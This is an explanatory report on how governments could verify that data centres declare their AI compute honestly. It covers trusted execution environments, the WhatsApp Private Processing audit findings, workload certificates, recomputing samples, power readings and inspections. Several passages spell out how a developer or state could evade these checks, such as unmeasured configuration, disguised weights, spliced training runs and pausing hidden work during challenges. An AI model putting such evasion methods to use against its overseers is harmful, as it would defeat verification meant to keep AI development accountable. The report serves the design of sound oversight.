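In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) imagines a company which declares that its 10,000 GPUs only run certain finished models. Its log lists when a server produced an output, and from which model and input, with hashes in place of the contents. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mostly by researchers at the policy institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways a declaration could be incomplete. An owner could run undeclared work in a declared data centre, or build one that it never declares.

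A cheat will choose whichever violation the verifier is least likely to notice. If the verifier would catch 95 percent of false declarations and 90 percent of forbidden work that the owner declares, but only 20 percent of hidden work, a careful cheat will hide the work, and the verifier will have a 20 percent chance of catching them.

### What attestation can answer

Attestation helps most with checking that declarations are accurate. If the attested program hashes the model, the input and the output and signs the hashes, the verifier has good evidence that the declared job ran.

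Remote attestation only partly helps to check compliance. It can show that a program included a required safety filter, or that a test ran on a particular model, but someone still has to judge whether the filter works and whether the test measures the danger. According to Baker and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

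Attestation provides almost no evidence that an operator has declared everything, because a confidential virtual machine's report covers only that virtual machine. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor could start another virtual machine on the same computer, with a different model or without any monitoring. Every report from the declared virtual machine would still be true. The isolation that protects a customer from the operator would also prevent an inspector's program from seeing what runs beside it.

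### What WhatsApp's auditors found

Attestation is good evidence of accuracy only if the measurement covers everything that affects the work. WhatsApp provides a well-documented test of this. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system that runs AI features, such as message summaries, inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) so that Meta cannot read the messages. The system uses confidential virtual machines on AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs, and the WhatsApp app verifies the attestation report.

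Meta commissioned two audits. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 findings from 12 weeks of work, eight of them of high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes four findings in which the app could have accepted an unsafe system:

| Assumption | How it could fail | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
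| The measurement covers everything that decides what runs | The system read configuration files after the measurement, so an insider could have made it load other code | Strict limits on what the settings may contain |
| The host describes the hardware truthfully | The measurement left out the tables that list the hardware, so a hostile hypervisor could have invented devices with access to protected memory | A custom bootloader checks the tables, and tampering changes the measurement |
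| Firmware reports its own version truthfully | Old firmware with a known flaw could have claimed to be up to date | The app uses the version in a certificate signed by AMD |
| A valid report is a recent one | The report contained no nonce, so an attacker who broke in once could have reused it indefinitely | Each report includes a random number from the current connection |

Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partly. It left eight minor ones unfixed and published its reasons. NCC Group (2025) carried out the other audit, mainly by reading the source code. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 21 vulnerabilities in that report and 49 across both, though some may overlap.

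Trail of Bits regards these as implementation mistakes rather than flaws in the idea of a TEE, and expects other systems to repeat them. That is reasonable, since Meta could fix the serious ones in software. However, Meta had invited the auditors and wanted them to find the gaps. A developer hiding a violation might leave such a gap on purpose and call it an oversight if anyone noticed.

An AI developer could exploit the same kind of gap to run an undeclared model, for example if an unmeasured setting decides which model the program loads. Hashing the model itself helps only if the hash covers the model's structure. A developer that wants to keep its model's design secret might hash only the numbers in the model, without their arrangement. The numbers 1 to 6 would then have the same hash whether they formed two rows of three or three rows of two, although the two tables would compute different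 things.

### What 1 percent can hide

If each of the 10,000 chips performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, the data centre performs $10^{19}$. An owner who hides 1 percent of this has $10^{17}$ operations a second to spend on something else. Reaching $10^{24}$ operations would take

$$\frac{10^{24}}{10^{17}} = 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 116\ \text{days}$$

Gloria Z, who rounds this to about 100 days, takes the $10^{24}$ limit from a treaty proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit where she was a fellow. The time depends heavily on the threshold and the hidden share:

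| Hidden share | $10^{24}$ operations | $10^{25}$ (EU threshold) | $10^{26}$ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 3.2 years | 32 years | 317 years |
| 1 percent | 116 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 5 percent | 23 days | 231 days | 6.3 years |
| 10 percent | 12 days | 116 days | 3.2 years |

These times assume that the hidden chips run at full speed. Training commonly achieves about half of a chip's theoretical peak, which would double the times. A data centre with 100,000 chips would cut them to a tenth.

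To be sure the owner of 10,000 chips could not secretly perform $10^{24}$ operations in a year, the verifier would have to account for all but 0.3 percent of the computing. The margin is 3 percent for $10^{25}$ operations and 32 percent for $10^{26}$. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to $10^{26}$. That would make it much easier to rule out hidden training above the threshold, but the rule would cover fewer models.

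Baker and colleagues aim to oversee only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. At the speed assumed here, 2,000 chips would perform about $10^{25}$ operations in two months. Baker and colleagues warn that sampling and approximation may not distinguish smaller violations from statistical noise, so a limit of $10^{24}$ operations requires more precision than they designed for. They also expect a given level of AI capability to need less computing over time, so a margin that is safe today may not be in a few years.

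### Workload certificates

To notice an undeclared virtual machine, a verifier needs evidence from software that controls the whole computer. Baker and colleagues outline such a system. They assume that the AI chips and the processors beside them use a form of Secure Boot that the owner cannot disable without leaving evidence. Approved system software would then always be running, and it would issue a signed *workload certificate* for each job:

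1. The developer loads the job and declares, in a fixed format, whether it is training a model or running a finished one. It also declares which memory locations or data packets will hold the model's weights, the training data and the users' inputs. The code it loads serves as its declaration of the code.
2. The system software checks this declaration against the code and the data. In training, for example, the weights should take part in the operations by which chips combine their results, and should be the job's main output. The software cannot simply assume that the output is the model, because a developer could encode a forbidden model in harmless-looking results.
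3. The chip signs a certificate that links the result to its origin. For a new model, the origin is the code and training data. For a piece of generated text, it is the model and the input.
4. The verifier checks compliance by running the required tests. The system software can run them itself, or the verifier can run them later on the logged data, under confidential computing.

An owner could still withhold the certificate for a forbidden job. Baker and colleagues describe four ways to prevent this, which a verifier could combine:

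| Method | How the verifier notices a missing certificate |
|---|---|
| Protected counter | The chip reports that it issued 412 certificates, but the owner delivers 409 |
| Continuous memory | The chip keeps all its certificates in memory and proves that it has not restarted, for example by returning a password it received at start-up |
| Compute accounting | The chip-hours on the certificates do not add up to the hours that the chips ran |
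| Offline licensing | The chip limits its own functions until the verifier confirms receipt |

An owner might also connect uncertified chips to the certified ones and use them for unrecorded work. The certified chips would therefore check that every other chip in the group runs the required software before working with it.

A limited version of workload certificates exists as open-source software, but Baker and colleagues say that nobody has solved the problem of recognising weights or data that a developer has disguised. They also doubt that the security features of current or next-generation chips are strong enough. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so they suggest starting with other methods.

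### Recomputing a sample

A verifier can test a declaration without trusting the chip's signature by repeating part of the work. While a model trains, its developer saves *checkpoints*, snapshots of the unfinished model. The verifier picks a checkpoint at random, runs the declared code on the declared data from there, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. For a finished model, the verifier can rerun a random sample of users' inputs.

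The developer will not want to hand over its model for this test. Baker and colleagues propose a *trusted cluster*, a small group of computers that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and secures the chips, so the developer cannot tamper with them. The developer controls what information leaves, so the verifier might learn only whether the test passed.

If a training run has 1,000 segments between checkpoints and the developer invented 50 of them, a verifier who reruns 30 at random has about a 79 percent chance of rerunning at least one invented segment. However, a developer could join parts of two genuine training runs and present them as one. Only the segment at the join would be false, and the same sample would have a 3 percent chance of including it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in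 the weights.

A patient developer might instead construct a whole false history that leads to the model it wants to declare. Researchers have proposed three safeguards:

- The model has to start from weights that are verifiably random.
- The training data has to be in a verifiably random order.
- Each checkpoint should have memorised the data it saw most recently.

Experiments on these safeguards have been limited. The training data also cannot be put in a random order if the model generates it while learning. The declared code may be misleading too. A "training" program could overwrite the weights with a finished model hidden in the data. The verifier can restrict this by requiring a standard code structure in which each step only adjusts the existing weights.

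A rerun of honestly declared work may also differ slightly from the original, because results depend on the type of chip and on random behaviour in the hardware. Baker and colleagues think developers can control this randomness with little overhead when running trained models. In some training experiments, the randomness was small compared with the signs of cheating.

An owner with hidden work has a reason to exaggerate the declared work, so recomputing samples also helps check that the declaration is complete. The owner could still report the same batch of users' requests twice to make its chips appear busy all day. Every rerun would match, so the verifier also needs to look for duplicates.

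### Evidence from outside the chip

Other checks use separate devices or people and do not require the verifier to trust what the AI chip reports about itself.

**Network taps** copy some of the data that passes between computers. They could help detect undeclared training spread across many servers, because those servers have to exchange data constantly. Connections between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so a tap can keep only samples. Links between the chips inside a server are even faster and often proprietary, and tapping them would require redesigning the hardware. Taps cannot read encrypted traffic without the keys, so they conflict with confidential computing.

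Taps would also need software that can tell from the samples whether the computers ran only the declared program, and nobody has solved this. The guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose would have an advantage over taps because it would see all of its chip's traffic.

**Power readings** can show that chips were busy, and the verifier can compare their hours with the declared work. One method estimates how many chip-hours the work should have taken:

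$$\text{explained chip-hours} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per chip-hour} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves on useful work. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips run for 7.2 million chip-hours. A chip with a peak speed of $10^{15}$ operations a second could do $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations in an hour. If the developer declares $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations and the verifier assumes 50 percent utilisation, the declared work accounts for about 6.7 million chip-hours. The remaining half a million chip-hours, or 7 percent, would be enough for nearly $10^{24}$ hidden operations.

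But an honest developer whose chips achieved only 46 percent would report the same figures. The verifier therefore needs to know the achievable utilisation very precisely, and that utilisation varies with the model, the hardware and the quality of the programming. Baker and colleagues mention that the training speed of Meta's Llama 3 model varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day, which is several times the 0.3 percent margin for a $10^{24}$ limit.

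A data centre's pattern of power use may also indicate the type of work it is doing. Classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from power and other readings, but only where the operator cooperated. Ansari found no published false alarm rate for detecting training from power alone, and no systematic test against operators who disguise their work.

**Memory challenges** test what a chip holds in memory at a particular moment. The verifier could require a calculation that uses the declared model's weights and set a deadline too short for the chip to load them from elsewhere. It could also send enough random data to fill the rest of the memory and ask for it back, which would leave no room for a large hidden model. An owner could still pause the hidden work during a challenge and resume it afterwards. Frequent, unannounced challenges would make this harder, but they would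 also interrupt declared work.

**Inspections** protect the other checks. Inspectors can look for unmetered power cables, hidden backup generators and extra network connections, and tamper-evident cameras could watch the equipment between visits. Baker and colleagues take some of these ideas from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear facilities for hidden rooms during construction.

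Every other figure has to agree with the **chip count**. If the owner has 10,500 chips and declares 10,000, it has hidden almost 5 percent of them. To find undeclared data centres, the verifier would have to track random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. This is harder for the millions of chips already sold, because somebody would first have to find out where they are and who owns them.

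Staff can also report undeclared work. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini names 1,254. It would be difficult to hide a large project from so many people or to rely on their silence. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the easiest measures to introduce quickly, but the reliability of these measures depends on how many people a violator needs and how loyal those people are. Automated AI research may reduce the number needed.

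Baker and colleagues argue that states could eventually build six such layers, including one that uses the chips' own security features, and that each could verify compliance separately. They expect cheats will probably be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The layers also share some weaknesses, since several need an accurate count of the chips.

### Starting from commercial private AI

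Gloria Z argues that governments should build on products that companies already sell. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the start-up Tinfoil have designed private AI services around confidential virtual machines. The user's software checks an attestation report before it sends any data, and an outside auditor could run almost the same check. The companies also need to publish code or logs to make these checks meaningful, so they have a commercial reason to solve problems that a government would otherwise have to fund work on.

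The approach could also protect privacy. An auditor could require the attested program to pass every request through a safety filter and record how much computing it used, without anyone reading the requests. Auditors could use the same method to check that a government was not using AI for surveillance.

One objection is that a state breaking a treaty is a different adversary from a dishonest cloud operator, which wants to save money or look at its customers' data. The state may own the building, have influence over the chip makers and employ skilled intelligence services. Gloria Z accepts this and adds that companies gain little from making their products resistant to such an adversary. She still thinks the many security problems can be fixed, though she considers trust in the chip makers' keys one of the hardest.

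Commercial demand also does little to ensure that data centres declare everything. WhatsApp users want to know that Meta can't read their messages, but have no reason to care what the computer next to the one handling them is doing. No private AI service has to prove to its customers that it isn't training another model elsewhere. Gloria Z says there is no settled design for checking that everything has been declared, and suggests combining power and network readings, random challenges and recomputation.

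Commercial products are therefore most promising for a regulator checking a company within its own country, where it can also demand accounts, question staff and prosecute false statements. Rival states could still use these products to help verify declared work. To search for undeclared work, they would need equipment that both sides had examined, and inspectors inside each other's data centres.
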